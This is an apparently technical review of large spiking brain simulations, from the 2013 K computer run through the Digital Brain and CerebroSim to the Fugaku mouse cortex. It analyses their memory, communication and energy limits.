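Sandberg's objection does not help anyone who wants to simulate a brain, and Stiefel and Coggan's figures are more useful for brain simulation than for AI. Scaled up to simulate a human brain in real time, the Blue Brain program would need 81 terawatts, almost 70 times the generating capacity of the United States. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 0.4 terawatts, a third of American capacity. However, the estimate assumes that nobody improves the program, and it includes all the time the processors spent waiting for data. Simpler neuron models would also need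 much less power.

### How long a thousandfold increase would take

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. The time this requires depends heavily on the trend:

| Trend | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Combined HPL speed of the TOP500, 2024–2026 | 20 months | 17 years |
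| Fastest listed machine on HPL, 2022–2026 | 4 years | 40 years |
| Best HPCG score, 2020–2026 | 12 years | 120 years |

The slower rates are based on very few machines, so one unusually large computer could change them a lot. The nine-month rate is based on more data, but it measures sales across the whole industry, not the size of any one machine. It also reflects a surge in spending that has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that growth fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

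Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for another 7.5 years because of the electricity the chips would need. If the energy efficiency of graphics processors keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it will improve about sevenfold in that time. The chips sold in one quarter would then draw roughly 150 times as much power as those sold in a quarter today. Slower growth would leave more time for efficiency to improve, but even the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues considered possible would not keep power constant. With that gain, a machine a thousand times as fast as LineShine would draw about 200 megawatts.

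Such a machine would sustain 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second on HPL. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain in real time with ion channels and compartments would take 10^22, more than four times as many.

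## The K computer run of 2013 and the limits of memory and networks

In August 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany announced that they had simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 11.3 petaflops. One second of activity took about 40 minutes to compute. The run filled K's available memory but needed only a tiny fraction of its arithmetic capacity, so a machine with faster arithmetic alone would have done little better.

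### A random network

Researchers from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) carried out the run using the NEST simulator. According to OIST, their network had 6 per cent more neurons and 16 per cent more synapses than the previous record. These figures were preliminary. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes a slightly larger network of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took up 82,944 eight-core processors and 1.07 petabytes of memory. NEST took 13 minutes to build the network and 41 minutes to simulate one second of its activity, about 2,500 times slower than real time.

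All the neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same parameters. Four fifths were excitatory, meaning that their spikes raised the voltage of the receiving neurons, and the rest were inhibitory, meaning that their spikes lowered it. Each neuron received 6,000 synapses from neurons that the program picked at random. Synapses between excitatory neurons changed strength according to the timing of spikes, which is a simple form of learning.

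The network had no brain areas or cortical layers, and its only input was random noise. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) said that the team wanted to test the limits of the software and of K, not to learn anything new about the brain. It also described the simulation as 1 per cent of the brain's network. That figure is correct if the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give, but the usual estimate of 100 trillion makes it 10 per cent.

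### Bytes per synapse

Updating one of these neurons takes about ten floating-point operations per step. For 1.86 billion neurons and 10,000 steps, that is about 1.9 × 10^14 operations, which K could in theory have finished in 0.02 seconds. Most of the program's work was delivering spikes.

Memory also limited the size of the network. Each processor held about 22,000 neurons and 134 million synapses. The neurons took up 25 megabytes, while the synapses and the tables for finding them filled almost all of the remaining 13 gigabytes or so.

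A year earlier, the same machine could hold only 100 million randomly connected neurons and a trillion synapses, according to *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*. In that version of NEST, a synapse took 48 bytes, plus 136 bytes of bookkeeping on a very large machine. NEST stores each synapse on the core that holds the receiving neuron, and it used to keep a list there of all the synapses from the same sender. This suited small clusters, where the lists are long and the overhead of each list adds little memory per synapse. But if a neuron has 10,000 targets spread at random over 640,000 cores, 98.4 per cent of the cores hold none of them, 1.5 per cent hold one, and about 0.01 per cent hold more. Nearly every list on K therefore held a single synapse, so the overhead of a whole list was added to almost every synapse.

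Kunkel and colleagues wrote a compact format for very short lists, which cut the bookkeeping to 24 bytes. They also shrank the synapse itself to 16 bytes, or 24 if it could learn. They replaced the receiving neuron's 8-byte memory address with a 2-byte index, which is enough to number 65,536 neurons on one core. They stored the delay in three bytes instead of eight, which lowered the longest possible delay from 58 million years to 28 minutes, but kept the weight at eight bytes to preserve its precision. The program also ran faster, probably because more of the smaller synapses fitted into the processors' caches.

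The K computer run averaged 96 bytes of memory per synapse. IBM's cat-scale network of 2009 needed only about 16, because the program could exploit the regular structure of the network's wiring. At 96 bytes per synapse, simulating a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would take 9.6 petabytes of memory.

Markus Diesmann, who led the K project, predicted in 2013 that exascale computers would be able to simulate a whole human brain at the level of neurons and synapses, and hoped they would arrive within a decade. The first exascale computer arrived in time, but memory had grown much less than speed. El Capitan's speed on the HPL benchmark is 160 times K's peak, but its 5.4 petabytes of memory are only about four times K's. Human-sized simulations have therefore had to compress their synapse data.

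### Tables that grew with the network

The 96 bytes include a cost that rises with the size of the whole network. In the 2013 version, every processor received every spike, and each core then checked whether it held any synapses from the neuron that had fired. For this it needed a table covering every neuron in the network, at about a third of a byte per neuron:

table memory per processor = 0.33 bytes × neurons in the network × cores per processor

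With 1.86 billion neurons and eight cores, the tables took up 4.9 gigabytes on each processor, more than a third of the available memory. With 86 billion neurons they would need 227 gigabytes, and each of K's processors had 16. Adding processors would not have helped, because each new one would also have needed the full set of tables.

Kunkel and colleagues had already eliminated a similar table that recorded which neurons were on which processor. NEST assigns neurons to processors in turn, so it can calculate a neuron's location from its number. For a billion neurons, removing the table saved about 318 megabytes on every processor.

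The table of connections was harder to remove. Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) replaced it in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* by splitting the information between sender and receiver. The receiving processor still stores the synapses, but the sending processor now lists where its own neurons' targets are, so it can send each spike only to the processors that need it. No processor has to look up neurons from the rest of the network. On large machines, the memory each processor needs then depends only on the neurons and synapses it holds.

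The new lists also take up memory, including eight bytes at the sender for each target. On machines with fewer than about 1,000 cores, the older version used less memory. But on K, the new version simulated 1.51 billion neurons with 16.8 trillion synapses, about 50 per cent more synapses than in the earlier run, and had room for a network about 20 per cent larger. The processors also have to exchange connection data before the simulation starts, which takes longer on larger machines. By December 2025, researchers had developed a method for constructing networks across thousands of graphics processors.

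Addressed spikes also saved time. In the 2013 network, each processor received an average of 12.6 million spikes at every exchange, and 93 per cent came from neurons with no targets on that processor. JUQUEEN, a supercomputer at Jülich, took about 30 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of half a billion neurons with the old version and about 5 minutes with the new one. Part of this gain came from running 64 threads (parallel streams of instructions) on each processor instead of 8. The old version needed too much memory to run 64.

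### Small messages and long waits

Even with addressed spikes, a random network uses a computer's communication links inefficiently. Each neuron has targets on only a small share of the processors, but the 22,000 neurons on one processor together have targets on nearly all of them, so every processor must be ready to send spikes to every other.

Neurons in the 2013 network fired 4.5 times a second, and the processors exchanged spikes every 1.5 milliseconds. In that time the neurons on one processor fired about 150 times. Each spike went to 6,000 targets, so the processor had to make about 900,000 deliveries, or about 11 to each of the other processors. If each delivery took eight bytes, a message would contain 88 bytes. One of K's links, which carried five gigabytes a second, could transmit that in 0.02 microseconds, but starting a message takes about a microsecond even on LineShine. A processor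 that sent its 83,000 messages one after another would need 83 milliseconds for every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time. Communication software reduces this by combining messages, but the extra copying and forwarding also takes computing time.

Processors also spend time waiting, because none can safely start the next interval until it has received all the spikes from the previous interval. A single processor with unusually active neurons therefore delays the rest.

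One way to reduce communication between processors is to replace random wiring with local connections. Neurons in the cortex connect most densely to their neighbours, so Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, divided a model of the cortex into square tiles, one for each of 63,504 processors on K. Each processor exchanged spikes only with those holding nearby tiles and kept computing while the spikes were in transit. The model had 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses and ran about 350 times slower than real time. It had more than three times as many neurons as the 2013 network, and its slowdown factor was one seventh as large. However, its connections reached no further than 1.3 millimetres, while a real cortical neuron gets about half its input from more distant neurons. Adding those connections would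 bring back much of the long-distance communication.

Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, reduce the waiting instead. Their program lets each processor continue before all the spikes have arrived and saves the recent states of its neurons. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to the moment the spike should have taken effect and recalculates its activity from there. If the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the mistaken spike. All processors synchronise every 20 steps, which limits how far back a correction can go. Longer intervals brought no further gain because they led to too many corrections.

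OACM also sends fewer and larger messages. It arranges the processes (running copies of the program) in an imaginary grid, and each one communicates directly only with those in its own row and column. A message to any other process passes through one intermediate process. With 696 processes, the largest number tested, each communicates directly with about 51 others instead of 695.

The test model represented 116 areas of the marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. OACM ran it up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, the simulator OACM is based on. On 174 compute nodes, each with two processors, OACM was 22.6 times as fast as NEST. This gap reflects scaling more than general speed. OACM was only four times as fast with 58 nodes, but NEST's running time then rose from 72 to 295 seconds as Feng and colleagues added nodes.

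### The memory wall

Engineers call the widening gap between how fast processors compute and how fast data reach them the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for arithmetic, for memory bandwidth (how much data a processor can read per second) and for interconnect bandwidth (how much data processors can send one another per second). Over 20 years, the differences between these rates become very large:

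| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3× | 59,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 110× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | 29× |

A program that now spends half its time on arithmetic and half on reading memory would run about 220 times faster after 20 years at these rates, even though arithmetic would be 59,000 times faster. It would then spend more than 99 per cent of its time reading memory. If the program now spent half its time sending data between processors instead of reading memory, it would run only 58 times faster.

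The plans for Fugaku, K's successor, show the same imbalance. Igarashi and colleagues expected each of its nodes to have 20 times the computing speed of a K node and 10 times the memory bandwidth, but only twice the network bandwidth.

### Which resource limits which model

In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (2020), Francesco Cremonesi and Felix Schürmann of the Blue Brain Project calculated how much these limits matter for different kinds of neuron. They counted the operations and data transfers in three published brain models and combined these counts with the speeds of an 18-core Intel processor to predict running times. They checked the predictions against benchmarks in which unconnected neurons received random input.

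The first model is the random network from the K run. The second also uses point neurons, but the effect of a synapse depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, so the program has to recalculate that effect at every step. The third has multi-compartment neurons. The table gives the requirements per neuron for one simulated second, and how many neurons the processor could simulate in real time if memory bandwidth were the only limit.

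| | K network | Point neurons with voltage-dependent synapses | Multi-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 230,000 | 17 million | 8.5 billion |
| Data moved | 1 megabyte | 130 megabytes | 31 gigabytes |
| Memory occupied | 270 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes | 2.9 megabytes |
| Neurons in real time | 16,000 | 790 | 1.7 |

The second model occupies the least memory because it lumps many synapses together.

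A multi-compartment neuron needs 37,000 times as many operations as a neuron in the K network, but all three models perform only 0.1 to 0.3 operations for each byte they move. At 0.23 operations per byte, the K network could use at most about 1.5 per cent of LineShine's peak, close to the 1 per cent that a whole-brain simulation reached on that machine.

The limits differ between models. In the K network, delivering spikes takes the most time, and the speed of delivery depends on how quickly memory responds and how many memory requests a processor can have open at once. Adding cores helps until about 17 of them use up the memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth alone limits the second model. It also accounts for about 60 per cent of the multi-compartment model's running time, with the rest spent on arithmetic and transfers between caches. Faster arithmetic would therefore help the most detailed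 model most. Cremonesi and Schürmann also estimated that a graphics processor would run all three models seven to nine times faster, largely because of its higher memory bandwidth.

They found that on large clusters, network latency, the delay before a message starts to arrive, eventually became the main limit for every model, while network bandwidth never did. Zanichelli and colleagues instead name interconnect bandwidth as a main bottleneck for simulations of mammalian brains. Latency is the more convincing explanation for messages as small as those in the K network, though bandwidth matters more when a program bundles spikes into larger messages.

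Cremonesi and Schürmann concluded that fast simulations of whole brains on general-purpose supercomputers were unlikely in the near future, and recommended designing dedicated hardware. Their prediction for large clusters depends partly on the assumption that every processor receives every spike and that messages travel round a ring, so the delay grows in proportion to the number of processors. They left out two methods that reduce the time spent waiting: sending spikes only to the processors that need them, and continuing to compute while messages are in transit.

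Simulations have since reached the size of a human brain, but that does not resolve Cremonesi and Schürmann's doubt that a simulation could be both that large and fast. Much smaller networks have run in real time, although message delays limit how much faster they can go. The marmoset test lies between these two cases. On 174 nodes, OACM took 13 seconds to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity in fewer than 10 million neurons, almost nine times as long as real time. Tripling the number of nodes had made it only 1.4 times faster.

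## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

In October 2005, eight years before the run on K, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons. The simulation took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors. Three other groups have since simulated networks with at least as many neurons as a human brain. IBM did so in 2012 on Sequoia, an American supercomputer. Fudan University in Shanghai followed with a model called the Digital Brain, and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou with CerebroSim, which runs on LineShine.

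| Run | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Hardware | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | about 10,000 | 27 processors at 3 GHz | 4.3 million |
| IBM on Sequoia | 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 | 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
| Digital Brain | 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
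| CerebroSim | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | 11.2 million cores | unknown |

The slowdown factor fell about 66,000-fold between the 2005 simulation and the Digital Brain. Most of that gain came from simulating 21 times fewer synapses on about 520 times as many processors. After adjusting for both, the gain per processor was only sixfold in almost two decades. This comparison is rough because the neuron models differed and the firing rates probably did too.

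### Izhikevich's cluster and IBM's chip model

Izhikevich calculated that storing his network's synapses would take 10,000 terabytes, far more than his cluster had. His program therefore stored none of them and regenerated the wiring at every one-millisecond step. He wrote that a single simulated second could not contribute much to neuroscience, and that he had wanted to learn what a simulation of this size requires.

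IBM's network modeled TrueNorth, a neuromorphic processor the company was designing. *Compass* (2012) describes the software that simulated the design and a compiler that could wire it according to the long-distance pathways of the macaque brain. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest run, which simulated 2.084 billion TrueNorth cores. In each core, 256 input lines cross 256 neurons, and each of the 65,536 crossings is a synapse that is either on or off. Multiplying the cores by the crossings gives the 137 trillion synapses in the table.

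One bit is enough for such a synapse, so all of them would fit into 17 terabytes. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only 256 inputs instead of several thousand. Wong and colleagues said that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the brain. Modha later estimated that a computer running this network in real time would need 12 gigawatts.

### The Digital Brain

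The Digital Brain was the first of these networks to use wiring data from a human. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, final version December 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues started from scans of a team member's brain. They divided the scanned brain into 23,863 small blocks, called voxels, and gave each a number of neurons proportional to its volume of grey matter.

Lu and colleagues based the connections on diffusion-weighted imaging, a scanning method that tracks the movement of water. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the scan indicates which parts of the brain have fibres running between them and roughly how many. Only 0.72 per cent of the pairs of voxels had any connection, which leaves about four million numbers. The program used these as probabilities to draw the individual synapses at random. Each number stands for about 12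 million synapses on average. The scans also do not show in which direction a fibre carries its signals, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

Neurons in the cerebellum received an average of 100 synapses each, and all others received 1,000. Multiplying these averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion synapses. This is exactly half of the reported 47.8 trillion, so the two figures probably reflect different ways of counting synapses.

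The 14,012 graphics processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which comes to 4.7 bytes for every reported synapse. The K computer run used at least 16 bytes for each of its compact synapses. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses, whereas Lu and colleagues describe tables that list each neuron's connections. Either way, the memory could not hold much detail about each synapse.

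To reduce communication, the program puts neurons that exchange many spikes on the same processor. This cut the heaviest traffic between processors by about half. The program also divides the processors into groups and sends messages between groups through "bridge" processors. This reduces the number of others that each processor contacts from about 14,000 to somewhat over 100, roughly the square root.

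Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Roughly quadrupling the number of spikes less than doubled the running time, so much of that time must have gone on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons. Leaving out synaptic delays and having processors exchange spikes only once per millisecond also made the simulation faster. When Lu and colleagues compared neuron updates every millisecond with updates every microsecond, the voltages differed by about 5 per cent over one simulated second, and the error tended to grow in longer runs.

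At a slowdown factor of 65, a week of brain activity would take 15 months to simulate. Wang and Aimone (2024), two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, point out in their commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. Studying those conditions would require simulations that run much faster than real time.

### Comparing the Digital Brain with brain scans

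Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the level of oxygen in the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become more active. Lu and colleagues used a standard model of blood flow to convert the simulated spikes into an fMRI signal and compared it with the signal from the person they had scanned.

They first recorded him at rest. An algorithm adjusted the strength of the synapses in each voxel, by type of neuron and synapse, so that the simulated signal followed the measured one. After they shifted one signal by two scans to remove a delay, the correlation between the two averaged 0.93 over all voxels, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the algorithm had continually used this same recording to correct the synapses, so 0.93 shows how closely the model can be made to fit a recording rather than how well it predicts one.

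In the second, harder test, the subject looked at pictures and rated how pleasant he found them. Lu and colleagues fitted only the input to the primary visual area and kept everything else in the model the same as in the resting state.

| Part of the brain | Correlation with the measured signal |
|---|---|
| Primary visual area (fitted) | 0.98 |
| Cerebellum | 0.79 |
| Subcortical regions | 0.37 |
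| Brainstem | 0.35 |
| Whole-brain average | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.53 means that the simulated signal accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in the real one. Lu and colleagues also used the simulated activity to predict the subject's ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, but there were only 30 ratings, all from one person.

Neither test depended much on the size of the network. Lu and colleagues first fitted a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, then used the same settings in larger networks, where the signals remained highly consistent. A network with 1/430 of the neurons was therefore enough to reproduce the scans. fMRI is also a coarse check on a model of single neurons. A voxel in the full model holds an average of 3.6 million neurons, and the scanner records one value for all of them every 0.8 seconds, so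 many different patterns of spikes would produce the same signal. Wang and Aimone praise the work as the first at this scale to combine measured biology with a mental task, but write that such experiments paint the brain only "in broad strokes".

### CerebroSim

CerebroSim has as many neurons as the Digital Brain and about twice the number of synapses reported for that model. Its builders also started from magnetic resonance scans. They placed 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels of cortex and 70 billion in 1,536 voxels elsewhere, and used diffusion-weighted imaging to set how densely the voxels connect. All the neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire. Unlike the Digital Brain, CerebroSim has synaptic delays. The program draws the delays and the synaptic weights at random from a normal distribution.

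The largest run used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, with 16 processes on each. The main difficulty was again the number of small messages. According to *CerebroSim*, an average process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. The network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending the messages separately would waste more than 90% of their capacity.

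The program therefore bundles messages by passing them along an imaginary grid of processes, as OACM does. At each hop it merges messages going the same way. Three-dimensional grids worked best. A grid of 64 by 64 by 72, for example, would hold all 294,912 processes. Each would have 197 direct partners, and no message would need more than three hops. A two-dimensional grid would need only two hops, but each process would have more than a thousand partners and the bundles would be smaller.

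The program also uses the delays, which average 76 time steps, to send some spikes early. It first sends the spikes due in the current step, then sends later ones while the processors are computing. The receiving process holds these until they are due. Sending spikes early does not change the model, and it uses the communication network when it would otherwise be idle. Together with the bundling, this made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication routines, which delivered every spike to every process, as on K in 2013.

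Once spikes arrive, many threads deliver them at the same time. If two threads add to the same neuron's input at once, both may read the old value, and one of the additions is lost. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other. CerebroSim instead assigns each receiving neuron to one thread in advance. Every thread reads the whole list of arriving spikes but handles only the synapses of its own neurons. This repeats some of the reading, but no two threads ever write to the same place, so they don't have to wait for each other.

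### How fast CerebroSim runs

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops, or 1.1 per cent of the 2.22 exaflops that its 18,432 nodes could in theory reach at a peak of 120.6 teraflops each. Such a low share is normal for a program that delivers spikes.

The program scales well. In the weak-scaling test, which went from 144 nodes to 18,432, it kept 91 per cent of the ideal speed, or 77 per cent when the developers included network setup and shutdown time. In the strong-scaling test, quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain network run 3.8 times as fast, which is 94 per cent of the ideal.

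Tests on a network half the size show the limits of adding more nodes. Going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes kept 93 per cent of the ideal speed, but going to 18,432 kept only 71 per cent. Each node then had so little computing to do that the program could no longer finish the communication in the meantime, so the last doubling of nodes made the simulation only about 1.5 times as fast. The full network would probably reach the same point at around 37,000 nodes, which is more than LineShine has.

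The slowdown factor cannot be computed from these figures, because *CerebroSim* does not state how much biological time was simulated. In the weak-scaling test, the computing took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. If this covered one second of biological time, the simulation ran about 2,900 times slower than real time, and if it covered a minute, about 48 times slower. In 2,900 seconds at 24.44 petaflops, the machine performed 7 × 10^19 operations. By the usual estimate of operations per integrate-and-fire neuron, that would be enough for several hours of brain activity, so the simulation would have run faster than real time. This is hard to believe, since the paper never mentions it. More likely, CerebroSim performs many more operations per neuron than the usual estimate.

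The biological results are also limited. The developers ran the model in a normal state and in one meant to represent epilepsy, and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. In the epileptic version, the excitatory neurons fire less regularly and in clusters. They judged this by looking at the plots and did not compare the plots with recordings from patients. The developers acknowledge a mismatch between such simulations and fMRI signals, and expect better models of blood flow to reduce it.

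### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

CerebroSim saves memory in two ways. Leaving out the index entries for neurons that have no targets on a process reduced memory use to 65 per cent in a test on 144 nodes. Not storing the synapses reduced it to 21.8 per cent.

The second method relies on the fact that a random number generator always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called a seed. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim computes a seed from the neuron's number, the group of connections involved and the timing of the spike, among other things. The generator then produces the targets, weights and delays of the neuron's synapses. The program discards these values after using them and generates the same ones when the neuron fires again. The machine has ample capacity for the extra arithmetic because it uses only about 1 per cent of its peak performance,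 and LineShine's cores have matrix units that the developers adapted to generate random numbers quickly.

Izhikevich's program worked on the same principle in 2005. Researchers at the University of Sussex later used the principle to run a model of the macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a single graphics card. Storing the weights alone, at four bytes each, would have taken 97 gigabytes, four times the card's memory. The simulation took 35 per cent less time than an earlier one on a supercomputer, according to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*.

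The method works only for synapses that never change. The weight of a synapse that learns depends on all the spikes that have passed through it, and no seed can reproduce that history. CerebroSim therefore has no learning, and neither does the Digital Brain. CerebroSim's developers instead say they left it out because biologists do not yet know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain.

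It also works only for wiring that a formula can describe. A real brain's connections result from its growth and experience, and nobody could find a seed that generates them, so a simulation would have to store each one. Identifying one of 86 billion possible target neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take about 460 terabytes. A more compact encoding could reduce this, since most connections are short. Four-byte weights would add 400 terabytes.

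LineShine could hold that much. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have 10.6 petabytes of memory, over twelve times the total, although most of it is of the slower kind. Regeneration therefore makes the simulation less demanding, but the obstacle to loading a particular person's wiring into a machine of this class is that nobody has measured that wiring, rather than a lack of memory.

### Storing every synapse on JUPITER

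A group led by the Jülich Research Centre in Germany wants to simulate a network the size of the human cortex and store every synapse. It plans to use JUPITER, a European exascale computer at Jülich with about 24,000 graphics processors. Golosio and colleagues projected from smaller runs on Leonardo, an Italian machine, that JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 processors. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reported the projection as something the group had already shown.

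For larger sizes, the researchers used a dry run. Four processes each built their share of a huge network as if all the other processes existed, and the researchers measured the time and memory this took. The test shows whether a network would fit in memory, but it doesn't simulate spikes, so it gives no slowdown factor. The projected size is also approximate. Neurons in the test network have 11,250 synapses each, so 100 trillion synapses would be enough for only about 9 billion neurons.

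*Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (Villamar, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much larger run by the same group, with 3.37 billion neurons and 37.96 trillion synapses on 12,000 of Leonardo's processors. The paper puts this at about a quarter of the human cortex, while Golosio and colleagues put a network of almost the same size at a tenth, because estimates of the number of synapses in the cortex differ so much. Neither paper gives a slowdown factor for the full machine. NEST GPU ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 processors when simulating the macaque model that the Sussex group used, which is a smaller and more realistic network.

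The software also no longer needs processors to exchange connection data before a simulation starts. The sending and receiving processors each start a random number generator from the same seed, so they generate the same list of connections. For the macaque model, this and other changes cut the construction time from 686 seconds to 56. The synapses are still stored in memory, so they could in principle change.

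### What a neuron count measures

The number of neurons is a poor guide to the size of a simulation. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of them are tiny cells with few inputs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper from the Digital Brain project, gives an average of 85 synapses for each. It also describes a 2019 simulation, run on the K computer, of a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. At 85 synapses per neuron, that network had 5.8 trillion synapses, about half as many as a 2013 simulation on K that had fewer than two billion neurons. Adding the cerebellum brings a model most of the way to 86 billion neurons but takes little additional computing power.

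CerebroSim has as many synapses as a human brain if the usual figure of 100 trillion is right, but only a tenth as many if the true number is near the top of the published range. The simulation is strong evidence that a present-day supercomputer has enough memory and a fast enough network for a human-sized model with simple neurons. Wang and Aimone had expected this in 2024, because the Digital Brain needed only about a tenth of an exascale machine's computing power to simulate what they took to be a tenth of the brain's synapses.

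A much smaller network can be more realistic. Jülich researchers have also built a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex from detailed anatomical data. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* gives its size as 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. The model has less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as CerebroSim, but each neuron has about 12,000 synapses, ten times as many as in CerebroSim.

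Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, argues that size matters in itself because "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". The human-sized runs have not tested this. A test would need the same model at several sizes and a task that only the large version can perform. The Digital Brain's small version, however, already matched the scans. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex was more sceptical, telling New Scientist, in remarks that Tangermann quotes, that simulations can reach the size of a brain but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

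Wang and Aimone expect the next increase in required computing power to come from more complex models that include learning, the randomness with which real synapses pass on spikes, and neurons with realistic branches. They think neurons, which now account for a small part of the computation in brain-scale simulations, may then need more computing power than synapses.

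## The mouse cortex on Fugaku and the cost of biological detail

The Digital Brain and CerebroSim reached 86 billion neurons by treating each neuron as a single point. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a much smaller but more detailed simulation, of a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It modelled each neuron as a branching shape made of hundreds of compartments. The simulation ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, over 90 per cent of the machine, and took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of activity.

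### Nine million branching neurons

The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the project with the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle. The team used the Allen Institute's measurements of cell types and of the pathways between regions to build a simulated cortex with 86 connected regions, according to the university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

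Earlier models with this much detail were smaller or ran much more slowly. *CoreNEURON* (2019) lists a model of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, with 219,422 neurons and 99.6 million compartments, or about 450 per neuron. The mouse model has 41 times as many neurons. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. The Blue Brain simulation in Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument had a similar number of neurons and ran 30,000 times slower. The energy for one simulated second has fallen only about eightfold since then, because Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, 110 times as much as Blue Brain's processors did.

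The neurons are less realistic than their shapes suggest. The team's simulator, Neulite, supports only one type of neuron model, which has its main ion channels around the cell body (Neulite, *Specifications and Limitations*). The branches therefore conduct current passively and cannot produce local spikes, which are one of the main reasons for dividing a neuron into compartments. The Allen Institute sets the channels with a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings and recombines the best ones. The algorithm fits each model neuron to a real cell's responses to one strength of current, and the researchers then test the model with the other stimuli they had applied to that cell (Allen Institute, *Perisomatic Single Neurons*).

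Neulite also places synapses at random points on the branches, although a synapse far from the cell body affects it less than one nearby. Neulite accepts only a constant current as outside input, so the model can show the cortex at rest, as in the video accompanying the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, but not its response to a picture. The model also has less than a third of the estimated 88.7 billion synapses in a real mouse neocortex.

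Arkhipov said the model still lacks plasticity (changes in the connections between neurons), the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once), and a detailed representation of sensory input. He said that modeling all three much better would require far more data than anyone has.

### The cost of one neuron

*CerebroSim* quotes an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops for the mouse simulation, which makes it possible to compare the two runs:

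| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | CerebroSim on LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 |
| Compartments per neuron | hundreds | 1 |
| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 2,900 | 1,160 |
| Nodes | 145,728 | 18,432 |
| Neurons per node | 62 | 4.7 million |
| Neurons per core | 1.3 | 7,700 |
| Sustained speed | 7.31 petaflops | 24.44 petaflops |

A LineShine node held about 75,000 times as many neurons as a Fugaku node. It is also about 35 times as fast on the HPL benchmark, so it held roughly 2,000 times as many neurons per unit of HPL performance. This ratio does not show how much computation each simulation needed per neuron per simulated second, because CerebroSim's slowdown factor is unknown.

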